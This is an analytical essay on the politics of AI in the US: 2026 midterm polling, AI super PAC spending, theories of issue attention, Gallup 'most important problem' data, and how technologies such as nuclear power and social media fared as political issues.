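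Democrats probably had a modest advantage on AI by the end of September, but it was recent and not firm. Of the seven issues in Quinnipiac's poll, AI had the largest share of voters who did not choose a party. In the *Times*/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

Politicians are less divided over AI than the debate might suggest. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

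In 2026, campaigns took up data centers, the one part of AI on which the parties differ, as the theory of issue ownership would predict. The issue was especially attractive to Democrats because Republican voters had also turned against data centers, while Republicans in Congress had not. The parties would probably have to take opposite sides on other AI issues, such as layoffs or safety rules, before campaigns took those up too.

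### What AI money bought in the midterms

The AI industry tried more directly to influence what politicians do about AI through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. By late June, groups in favour of AI safety had spent nearly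 $28 million, compared with $22 million by pro-industry groups, according to figures from the AI news site Transformer reported in Fortune (2026).

Much of this money went into one contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but it is not clear that this changed which AI policies the district's next representative would support.

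Voters who saw the advertisements often wouldn't have known they had anything to do with AI. In Texas, a Leading the Future group spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a Trump conservative and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries, according to Fortune (2026). This is a sensible way to win a seat for an ally, but it does little to make voters think about AI.

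Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued in June that the AI industry's campaign spending had made AI more visible to voters. The clearest example came in South Carolina's Senate race, where two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive seat in November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

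By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to federal spending records analysed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have been copying the cryptocurrency industry, which gives money to likely winners to earn their goodwill. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

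That strategy makes win rates almost meaningless. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive races. White also found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losers.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger about data centers with helping Democrats to win. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. Without the share of boosters among Republicans who held on to similar seats, that figure is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. If most Republicans in close races were boosters, most of those who lost would have been boosters too.

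Party alone explains much of the pattern. It was a bad year for Republicans, and Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. In Florida's 25th District, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won by five points. He more likely won because he was a Democratic incumbent in a good year for Democrats than because voters shared Leading the Future's preference for light AI regulation.

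Ballot measures are better evidence about AI itself because voters decide on a proposal, not a candidate's whole record. Stan reported that on the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. People in places that hold these votes are likely to object to data centers already, so the result can't be applied to the whole country. It does give local politicians a good reason to raise the subject.

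## How fast can an issue rise, and what does it push aside?

An issue can become one of the country's top concerns within a month and drop back almost as fast. In early February 2018, less than half a percent of Americans named guns as the most important problem. Later that month, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. In early March, 13% named guns, making it the second most common answer, but by May the share had fallen to 3%, according to Jones and Saad (2018), in *Gallup Poll News Service*.

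A year of readings near 1% is therefore weak evidence about where AI will stand in 2028. But most issues near 1% stay there, and those issues are rarely written about.

### What theories of attention predict

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to many domestic problems follows a cycle. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. Before the problem is widely known, conditions may already be bad and specialists alarmed, but most people pay little attention.
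2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, often while another issue is entering its second stage.
5. The issue stays in limbo, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes set up in the second stage often carry on.

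The cycle predicts a fast rise and a slower fall, but Downs didn't expect every problem to follow it. He had in mind problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements most people benefit from, and stop being exciting to watch. If a problem makes most people suffer, they stay aware of it without news coverage.

AI only partly fits the first stage. Specialists are alarmed, as Downs would expect, but much of the public is too, although it ranks other problems higher.

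The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that attention to an issue and policy on it barely move for long periods and then change a great deal at once. In the quiet periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls policy on the issue, and outsiders mostly accept the group's description of it. Critics make no progress until they find a new description that catches on, or a court, committee or state legislature that will listen. Politicians and journalists then copy one another, so growing attention attracts more attention.

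If that is right, a trend line is a poor guide, because most changes will be tiny, a few will be huge, and fewer will be medium-sized than in a bell curve. The theory is much less help in predicting when a jump will happen, since a year at 1% could come before either a jump or another ten years at 1%.

In a 1995 article on four decades of answers to the most important problem question, Maxwell McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu found that the public's concerns had become more varied and that issues were moving on and off the agenda faster. Gallup's later figures loosely fit the first finding. In October 1978, 83% of Americans named inflation, according to Gallup's *Economy Entrenched as Nation’s Most Important Problem*. Since 2001, the highest figure for any category has been the 58% who named the economy in November 2008, and in September 2026 the leading category had 30%. A more varied agenda probably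 has more room for a new issue named by 5% or 10% of people, and less for one that dominates.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, had earlier turned the idea of limited room into a model. With one competing issue, it is:

change in *P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

*P* is the share of people concerned about the issue, and *Q* is the share concerned about the competing issue. *M* and *N* are the amounts of news about the issue and its competitor, and *b* and *c* measure how effectively each kind of news persuades people. The first term represents people who switch to the issue, and the second represents people who switch away from it.

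In this model, a small issue is held back by a lack of coverage, not by its size. Suppose news about other subjects draws away a tenth of an issue's followers each month. An issue at 20% loses two points, while an issue at 1% loses only a tenth of a point and has nearly everyone left to convert. As an issue grows, it has more followers to lose and fewer people left to win, so it needs a steady supply of news just to stay where it is.

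### Is attention zero-sum?

The strict version of the claim is that whatever one issue gains, the others lose. Zhu tested this with data from June 1990 to April 1991 on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict, and the recession. News coverage was measured by weekly counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the three networks' evening broadcasts.

The war and the deficit did compete. War news drew people's concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as American forces built up, and deficit news drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown in October. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy.

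That is a useful exception, but the test was weak. Zhu had only 16 usable polls for 48 weeks and estimated the missing weeks by linear interpolation, and the three issues made up only about 40% of the public's answers.

The weeks after 11 September 2001 look like a much clearer case of crowding out. Gillespie, in *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem*, gives Gallup's full results for 7–10 September and 11–14 October. Terrorism went from no mentions to 46%. Together, terrorism, fear of war, national security and the loss of personal freedoms gained about 69 percentage points, while all the other categories combined lost about 64. Economic problems fell from 39% to 20%, education from 11% to 3% and crime from 7% to 1%. A better economy is unlikely to explain the drop in economic mentions, since they had been rising that summer and the attacks did not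 improve economic conditions.

But some of this comes from how the question is asked. Gallup asks for the most important problem, and most people name only one or two, so somebody who adds terrorism will usually drop something else. Even so, new answers don't always replace old ones one for one. Between March and April 2004, as fighting in Iraq got worse, the share naming Iraq or fear of war rose from 11% to 26%, while the share naming economic problems fell only from 47% to 43%, according to Gallup (2004). The total number of answers rose from 131 to 143 per 100 people, so most of the new mentions of Iraq were added to the problems people were already naming.

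A better test is whether people's views of the other problems change, as well as how they rank them. Psychologists sometimes speak of a "finite pool of worry", meaning that more worry about one threat leaves less for the rest. The summer of 2020 is evidence against a strong form of this idea. Gallup reported that from early June to July, the share of Americans naming the coronavirus rose from 20% to 30%, while the share naming any economic problem fell from 19% to 9%. Yet the share rating economic conditions as "poor" fell only from 36% to 33% over the same weeks, according to Gallup's long-run series.

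Arizona Christian University (2020) got a similar result when it compared surveys from February and mid-April of that year. Adults chose the four most significant issues facing America. Of the more than forty issues the university tracked, only seven changed by a statistically significant amount, and four of those rose. Healthcare, which presumably absorbed much of the worry about the virus, rose from 37% to 42%. In Gallup's open-ended question, the coronavirus rose from few or no mentions to 45% over the same weeks.

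Terrorism followed the same pattern over a longer period. By August 2010 only 1% of Americans named it the top problem, yet 75% called it extremely or very important to their vote, according to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010).

Issues compete for rank much more than for concern. If 10% of people named AI as their top issue, those who worry about the climate or healthcare would probably keep worrying about them, but fewer would name them first. That could still matter a lot to campaigners for those causes, because a Senate committee has limited time.

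It is harder to predict which issues AI would push aside. In October 2001, education and crime lost a larger share of their mentions than the economy did, which suggests that mid-ranked domestic issues are the most likely to lose attention. Issues that people connect with AI might gain mentions instead, as the recession did from war news. A wave of AI layoffs, for example, would very likely raise mentions of unemployment.

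### Fast rises since 2001

The table lists some of the fastest rises in Gallup's data and what fell at about the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the rises caused the falls.

| Issue | Start | Peak | Months | Trigger | What fell | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 0%, Sept 2001 | 46%, Oct 2001 | 1 | Attacks of 11 September | Economic problems, 39% to 20% | 19% after a year, 11% after five, 1% by 2010 |
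| All economic problems | 22%, Oct 2007 | 86%, Feb 2009 | 16 | Financial crisis and recession | Iraq, 33% to 9% by Dec 2008 | Years; 39% named jobs alone in Sept 2011 |
| Fuel prices | 3%, Feb 2008 | 25%, June 2008 | 4 | Expensive petrol | No clear loser | 1% by Dec 2008 |
| Guns | Under 0.5%, Feb 2018 | 13%, March 2018 | 1 | Parkland shooting | Immigration, 15% to 9% | 3% by May 2018 |
| Coronavirus | No reading, Feb 2020 | 45%, April 2020 | 2 | Pandemic and lockdowns | Government, 32% to 20% | 8% by June 2021, 20% in Jan 2022, 3% in March 2022 |
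| Race relations | 1%, April 2020 | 19%, June 2020 | 2 | Killing of George Floyd | Coronavirus, 45% to 20% | 16% in July 2020, 5% by Jan 2022 |
| Inflation | 8%, Jan 2022 | At least 17%, from March 2022 | 2 | Rapid price rises | Coronavirus, 20% to 3% | Still 13% in Sept 2026 |
| Immigration | 10%, Jan 2026 | 20%, Feb 2026 | 1 | Federal agents killed two US citizens | Government, 32% to 29% | 8% by May 2026 |

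The economy took longest to rise, but it rose much higher than any other issue, in a series of jumps. Mentions of economic problems went from 22% to 31% in the first month, while mentions of Iraq fell by the same nine points, Gallup (2007) reported. Early in 2008, the share of people naming the economy in general nearly doubled in a month, from 18% to 34%, according to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem*. The collapse of the banks that autumn pushed the total for all economic problems to 77% by November. Mentions of Iraq would probably have declined anyway, because violence there was falling.

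The coronavirus is the clearest case of a new problem rising straight to the top of the public's concerns. In Gallup's polling, mentions of it rose from 13% in early March 2020, when the effects were only starting to be felt in the United States, to 45% in April. Mentions of the government fell from 32% in February to 27% in March and 20% in April, UPI (2020) reported. They had risen to 23% by July. The Ethan Allen Institute's *12 Things Americans Consider to Be Bigger Problems than Climate Change* quotes the race relations figures from the same Gallup series. The institute was making a case about climate change, but its coronavirus figures match Gallup's.

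January 2022 is a slightly misleading start date for inflation's rise, because mentions had already reached 8% by then. Less than half a percent of Americans had named the cost of living in February 2019, and much of the increase presumably came as prices took off in 2021. The last and fastest part of the rise came between January and March 2022, when mentions went from 8% to 17% in Gallup's monthly table. Mentions of the coronavirus fell over the same months, but a receding wave of infections explains that better than rising prices do.

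Immigration's rise in early 2026 was partly a recovery from a dip in January, since 19% of Americans had named it the top problem in December. The rise came after federal immigration agents killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that mentions rose among Republicans (19% to 32%), Democrats (5% to 18%) and independents (8% to 15%). Republicans mostly complained about illegal immigration and the border, and Democrats about how federal agents were treating people. A rise in one Gallup category can therefore include people who want opposite things. The same could happen with AI if some people named it because the government was doing too little and others because it was holding the industry back.

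### What the fast cases have in common

Most of these rises followed an event that became widely known within days and whose cause was clear without expert explanation, as in Parkland and Minneapolis. News coverage was nearly constant in every case, which fits Zhu's model, but Gallup's tables don't measure coverage, so they can't be used to separate its effect from the event's.

Direct personal harm seems to affect how long a rise lasts more than how fast it happens. Few Americans had been shot at or had dealings with immigration agents, and concern about guns and immigration faded within three months. Race relations rose from 5% to 18% of mentions in July 2016, when police killed two Black men and a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, then fell to 7% in August, according to Gallup. Almost everyone pays higher prices, and the cost of living still drew 9–14% of mentions between September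 2023 and March 2024 (Gallup, 2024). This difference in how long concern lasts is roughly what Downs would have expected.

Personal harm also explains some quick falls. When petrol became cheap again in late 2008, the share of people naming fuel prices as the most important problem fell from 25% to 1% in six months, because the problem had eased and not because people were bored with it. The share naming the coronavirus was down to 8% in June 2021, after millions of Americans had been vaccinated, but rose to 12% in July, as Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021) shows, and was at 20% the following January. Wlezien's account of "important problems" predicts that people will respond in this way as a problem gets better or worse.

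Terrorism is harder to explain, because it stayed above 10% in some readings for five years even though it hurt very few Americans. Two wars and constant government talk about terrorism must have helped keep it there. After four years at 1%, it rose again to 4% in September 2014, VOA (2014) reported. It was the most common answer in December 2015, at 16%, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, according to The Washington Times (2015). By the next September it had dropped to 5%, and in August 2026 it was below 1%, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

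Major news events don't always make an issue a top public concern. After Russia invaded Ukraine, "situation with Russia" rose from under half a percent in January 2022 to 9% in March, then fell to 5% in April. The war with Iran raised "war in the Middle East" to 8% in April 2026.

Part of the reason is how pollsters code answers. Another 5% of answers that April were about wars in general or fear of war, so a pollster who combined the two categories could have reported as much as 13%. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) describes another open-ended survey in which the war was the main concern for several weeks, until the economy became the main concern again in late April. Pollsters could split up answers about AI in the same way.

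These cases suggest that the timing of an AI incident would matter a good deal. Public concern about a single alarming incident in 2027 that did no lasting harm to most people would probably fade well before November 2028. If the same incident happened in September 2028, concern could be near its peak on election day. Harm that continued every month, such as job losses spreading from one industry to the next, could still be a major issue on election day even if it began much earlier.

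### How often does a small issue take off?

The table includes only issues that rose, so studying these cases alone would make a quick rise look typical. To find the base rate, meaning how often comparable issues have risen in the past, one has to start with every small issue and count how many took off.

Gallup's full tables allow a rough count, which uses four starting dates. For each date, the count below lists every named category then under 2%, including those with no mentions that month, and shows whether it passed 10% in the next two years, roughly the time left before the 2028 election.

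| Starting date | Named categories below 2% | Passed 10% within two years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001, before the attacks | 25 | 2 (terrorism; fear of war) |
| September 2016 | 28 | 1 (guns) |
| February 2019 | 33, plus the coronavirus | 1 (coronavirus) |
| January 2022 | 29 | None |

The coronavirus has to be added by hand because it didn't exist in February 2019, which brings the total to 4 out of 116, or about 3%. Treating the cases as independent gives a range of roughly 1% to 9%, but the real uncertainty is wider because a single shock can lift several categories together, as happened in 2001. The first list dates from the week of that year's attacks, and leaving it out lowers the rate to 2 out of 91, or about 2%. Four is a minimum, though, because a count this rough can miss a category that spiked for a single month.

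The result also depends on the starting dates. Inflation narrowly fails to qualify because it was under 0.5% in February 2019 and didn't reach 10% until February 2022. Race relations doesn't qualify because it was at 5% in February 2019, although it had fallen to 1% just before it jumped to 19%.

At least three more of these categories reached a lower threshold of 5%: national security and the loss of personal freedoms in 2001, and Russia in 2022. That makes at least 7 out of 116, or 6%.

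In three of the four periods, at least one small issue passed 10%. So it wouldn't be surprising if an issue that hardly anyone names today became a major concern by 2028, but it is hard to predict which one. In February 2019, a forecaster could have chosen from 33 categories, and every choice would have been wrong.

AI's chances are probably better than the 3% base rate. Many of the small categories are permanent complaints, such as welfare and the media, with no reason to rise in any given year. But AI is changing quickly, most people already worry about it, and politicians have started to campaign on parts of it. How far above 3% to go depends on the forecasting method, and reasonable people could differ by a lot.

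There are also reasons not to move up too far. "Advancement of computers/technology" was already on Gallup's list in 2001, at less than half a percent, and it was not above 1% in any of the full tables used for this count, over a period that included the spread of smartphones and social media and the first years of ChatGPT. Each of the four small categories that passed 10% did so after an event that killed Americans, while worry about AI has so far grown without one.

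## How have earlier technologies fared as political issues?

Americans have seldom named a new technology as one of the country's top problems, with nuclear weapons the main exception. When they feared a technology, they mostly told pollsters that the problem was war or unemployment. Governments sometimes passed major laws on the technology anyway.

### Sputnik and the automation scare

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. *The New York Times* mentioned it in 279 articles between 6 and 31 October, according to Wikipedia's *Sputnik crisis*. The rocket worried people more than the satellite did, because a rocket that could reach orbit could presumably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

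Most of the alarm was in Washington and the press. A year later, the social psychologist Donald Michael, who had gone through the polls, gave a talk that is recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one poll, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Michael concluded that leaders had misjudged the public's interest because they inferred it from the amount of news coverage.

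Michael may have understated the fear. American Heritage reports that by early 1958 more than a third of Americans thought the Soviets could destroy most US cities within hours. But there was little immediate political damage. In Gallup's record of which party people trusted with the country's top problem, President Eisenhower's Republicans went from a one-point lead in May to a two-point deficit just after the launch. They trailed by 16 points the following March, but by then the country was in a recession.

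Eisenhower tried to calm people down about Sputnik, assuring reporters that it posed "no additional threat", according to NASA's history. Congress still acted quickly. In 1958 it created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more teaching of science and languages. These laws expanded American technology instead of restricting it, which is also what politicians usually want when they describe AI as a race with China.

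The automation scare of the early 1960s was about jobs. Factories were installing machines that could run parts of an assembly line, and unemployment reached 7% at one point, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). In June 1960, while running for president, John F. Kennedy told a union audience in Michigan that the problems of automation were national and needed government leadership (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*).

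Kennedy's May 1961 speech to Congress is famous for proposing a moon landing, but much earlier in it he proposed retraining several hundred thousand workers, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) points out. The proposal led to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Kremen writes in *MDTA* that the country hailed the act as the first major law of its kind since 1946.

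Economists disagreed about whether machines were to blame for unemployment. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes structuralists, who thought automation was the main cause, and expansionists, who blamed weak demand. Events supported the expansionists' view. Congress cut taxes in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War rose, and unemployment was below 4% by 1966. That year, a national commission on automation reported that demand had grown too slowly to keep people in work.

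Fear of automation persisted after the job market improved. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" that was still growing in the mid-1960s. It is hard to tell how highly the public ranked automation as an issue, because pollsters would have counted many of these worries under unemployment, as they would worries about AI layoffs.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident frightened many people. Before it, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points in Harris polls. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, found that this lead shrank to one point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, fell again when a presidential commission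 reported in October, and was 12 points in January 1980. The accident did lasting damage to support for nuclear power, but only about half as much as the first polls suggested.

People felt differently about plants near their homes. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears*, the share who opposed one in their area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 73% in June 1986, two months after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Local opposition had already grown before Three Mile Island. Harris found 56% opposed in October 1978, and a CBS News/*New York Times* poll just after the accident found almost no change. Opposition to data centers also grew without a disaster in 2026.

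Nuclear power didn't become a leading national problem even after Chernobyl. In a Gallup poll reported four months later, the problems named most often were unemployment (23%), international tensions (20%), the budget deficit (13%) and drug abuse (8%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

After the accident at Three Mile Island, regulators tightened safety rules and American utilities stopped ordering new reactors. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already cut orders sharply, so the accident was only part of the reason. Italy closed its nuclear plants after voting against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. France kept building them, although 97% of the French had heard of Three Mile Island and only 13% thought France was immune to such an accident, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*.

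### Nuclear weapons

Fear of nuclear war became a top public concern in the 1980s, but not when the campaign against nuclear weapons was largest. The campaign called for a "freeze", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying these weapons. About a million people rallied for a freeze in New York in June 1982. That autumn some 18 million Americans voted on freeze measures, and about 60% were in favour, according to *New York City, 1982*, an account by the campaign group Nukewatch.

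Time's *America's Fretful Mood* reported that 63% of respondents in a poll about a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. Yet in October 1982 just 3% named war or international tensions as the country's most important problem. The table shows Gallup's results from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*.

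| Date | Unemployment | Fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 61% | 3% |
| October 1983 | 41% | 14% |
| February 1984 | 29% | 11% |
| January 1985 | 20% | 27% |
| April 1987 | 13% | 23% |
| September 1988 | 9% | 5% |
| November 1989 | 3% | 1% |

Unemployment very likely kept down the share of people who named war as the top problem in 1982. That share rose as jobs came back, although by 1985 the nuclear freeze campaign was past its peak. If AI stays near 1% in a year when prices dominate, the reason may be worry about prices more than a lack of concern about AI.

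The 27% overstates fear of nuclear weapons themselves, because the category was broad. In a January 1986 Gallup poll that separated the answers, international tensions came to 30%, including 11 points for the threat of nuclear war and the arms race and 11 for terrorism and the Middle East, the Los Angeles Times reported that February. So fear of a technology can account for more than 10% of answers on its own, at least when two hostile governments have thousands of the weapons aimed at each other.

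Publicity alone had much less effect. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan began a campaign about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. In November 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. But Powell (2023) found in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that expectations of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, and Gallup's war category fell from 14% before the campaign and the film to 11% afterwards. This case closely parallels the extinction warning of September 2026, and it suggests that a vivid warning does little to raise an issue's rank when people already know about the danger.

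Powell also cites a study of high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics. Those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated tended to be less interested. Warnings that AI could kill everyone might likewise draw some people into politics and put others off it.

The nuclear freeze campaign influenced politicians before the issue rose in the polls. Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions in both chambers on 10 March 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982). According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, campaigners made an advertisement against Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, for opposing the freeze, but no television station in six of their target areas had yet agreed to sell them time. Michel kept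 his seat. In December Congress held up money for the MX missile, which *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called the first time a modern president had lost a vote on funding for an important weapon.

The nuclear freeze campaign never achieved a freeze. The House passed a weakened resolution in 1983, but the Senate didn't, and Reagan won 49 states the next year. In December 1987, he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles. By September 1988, only 5% of Americans named war as the country's most important problem. Worry about nuclear war faded more slowly. In the class of 1989, 52% of high-school seniors still worried about it at least sometimes, compared with 22% in the class of 1996, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*.

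An earlier treaty, the 1963 test ban, also reduced public concern about nuclear war, but with less justification. It moved nuclear tests underground, where they no longer put radioactive fallout into milk and wheat, but the United States carried out more tests in the next five years than in the previous five. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) reports that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem in 1959 and only 16% did in 1965. Boyer took the figures from two different polling books, so the questions may not have matched.

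Boyer thinks the treaty's appearance of progress was one reason for the loss of interest, along with others such as the Vietnam War and better relations with the Soviets. A law that dealt with the most visible harms from AI could similarly reduce worry about the less visible ones.

### Social media after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. People feared for their privacy and worried that campaigns could use such data to manipulate voters. In April Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent two days answering questions in Congress.

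The scandal had no lasting effect on the public agenda, and Gallup's technology category was still no higher than 1% in February 2019. The category may have risen briefly in 2018, but the scandal competed for attention that spring with the Parkland shooting.

Governments still did a fair amount. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, mainly because a property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the November ballot and agreed to withdraw it if legislators acted. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Congress debated a general privacy law for years afterwards without passing one. The European Union's data protection rules took effect in May 2018, but they weren't a response to the scandal, because the EU had adopted them two years earlier.

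Other complaints about social media later got further in legislatures than privacy had. In 2024 Congress voted to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban, which supporters argued was a matter of national security. The same year, Australia passed a law to keep children under 16 off social media, which supporters presented as child protection. AI's critics may also get further by campaigning against a specific harm than against the technology as a whole.

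### Climate change

Climate change is the closest long-run comparison with AI. Scientists have warned about it for decades, its worst effects lie in the future, and many people worry about it without putting it first. In March 2026, 44% of American adults told Gallup that they worried a great deal about it, the third-highest figure in a series that began in 1989, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Yet in every month from April to September, only 1% named the environment as the country's top problem, and that category also includes pollution and other environmental complaints.

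The environment has occasionally scored higher, reaching 8% in April 1990, shortly before the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day and a year after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It fell to 5% by July and to 2% by the following March, after a recession and a war with Iraq. Congress passed a major expansion of the Clean Air Act in autumn 1990, when public attention was already falling.

People seem to think of the environment as a problem for later. In 2001, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and the environment ranked sixteenth. When Gallup asked what the most important problem would be in 25 years, it ranked first. In 2026, 25 years later, still only 1% named it as the most important problem. The respondents may have been right about how serious environmental problems would become, but they didn't predict what Americans would say when asked. So a poll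 in which Americans predict that AI will be the country's biggest problem in ten or twenty years would be weak evidence that they will ever name it as the biggest problem.

Question wording produces a similar gap, as in the experiment by Yeager and colleagues. In 2009, the same Stanford researchers asked people how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems, and 76% wanted a lot or a great deal, according to *Priority*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group. Many voters apparently want the government to work on such problems even if they don't rank them as the most important.

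Climate change does better when surveys give respondents a list of issues, though still not very well. Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* shows that when respondents could choose three issues in 2026, 14.5% picked climate change, 45% the economy and 38.6% inflation. AI already worries people about as much as climate change does. UPI reported that in Gallup's March survey, 46% worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, two points more than for climate change.

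Party is the biggest divide on climate change. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about it, according to a Pew poll covered in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap hasn't been below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked the question. This kept the issue important in Democratic primaries, where candidates competed to offer the most ambitious plan, and gave most Republicans little reason to cooperate.

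Congress passed the largest American climate law in August 2022, when 37% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important and only a few percent named the environment. The law approved about $370 billion for clean energy and related programmes, mostly over ten years. Democrats called it the Inflation Reduction Act, which shows they thought voters wanted to hear about inflation.

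The Inflation Reduction Act passed even though the public ranked climate change low among its priorities. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, their activists and donors cared a lot about the climate, and experts had spent years working out what a bill should contain. The law mostly offered tax credits, so few voters would notice any cost to themselves. Democrats also used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where the bill passed 51 to 50. The House climate bill of 2009 had most of the same support, but it would have put a price on carbon emissions and needed 60 votes in the Senate.

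The 2022 law was also fragile. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of its tax credits, including those for electric cars, wind and solar power. Republicans could do this fairly safely, since hardly anyone named the environment as the top problem and most who did were probably not their voters. One party can pass a major law on an issue the public ranks low, but it can't count on the public to defend the law afterwards.

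Other countries' experience with climate change is mixed. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, and only a handful of MPs opposed it. Both Labour and the Conservatives supported the act, and it has lasted much longer than the American tax credits did, though the Conservatives have since turned against it. In Germany, climate change did top the list of problems people named for much of 2019, when schoolchildren were striking over it, and the government passed a national climate law that December. Within months, the coronavirus had replaced climate change as the public's top concern.

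### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI differs from climate change in several ways that could affect its rank, and they don't all point in the same direction.

AI changes much faster than the climate, which warms by a fraction of a degree per decade and so gives people time to get used to it. An AI system can gain a new ability between one election and the next. This speed makes a sudden jump in attention before November 2028 more likely for AI, but it also makes good legislation harder to write, because AI's critics have had a few years to prepare their bills while climate advocates had decades.

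Wide use seems to do little to make a technology a major political issue. Facebook had more than two billion users when the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and technology still didn't rise on Gallup's list. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, so they could easily think of it when polled. But people who use a product every day also have something to lose from restrictions, as drivers do from a petrol tax. Wide use may therefore lead to weaker laws, if anything, and have little effect on where AI ranks.

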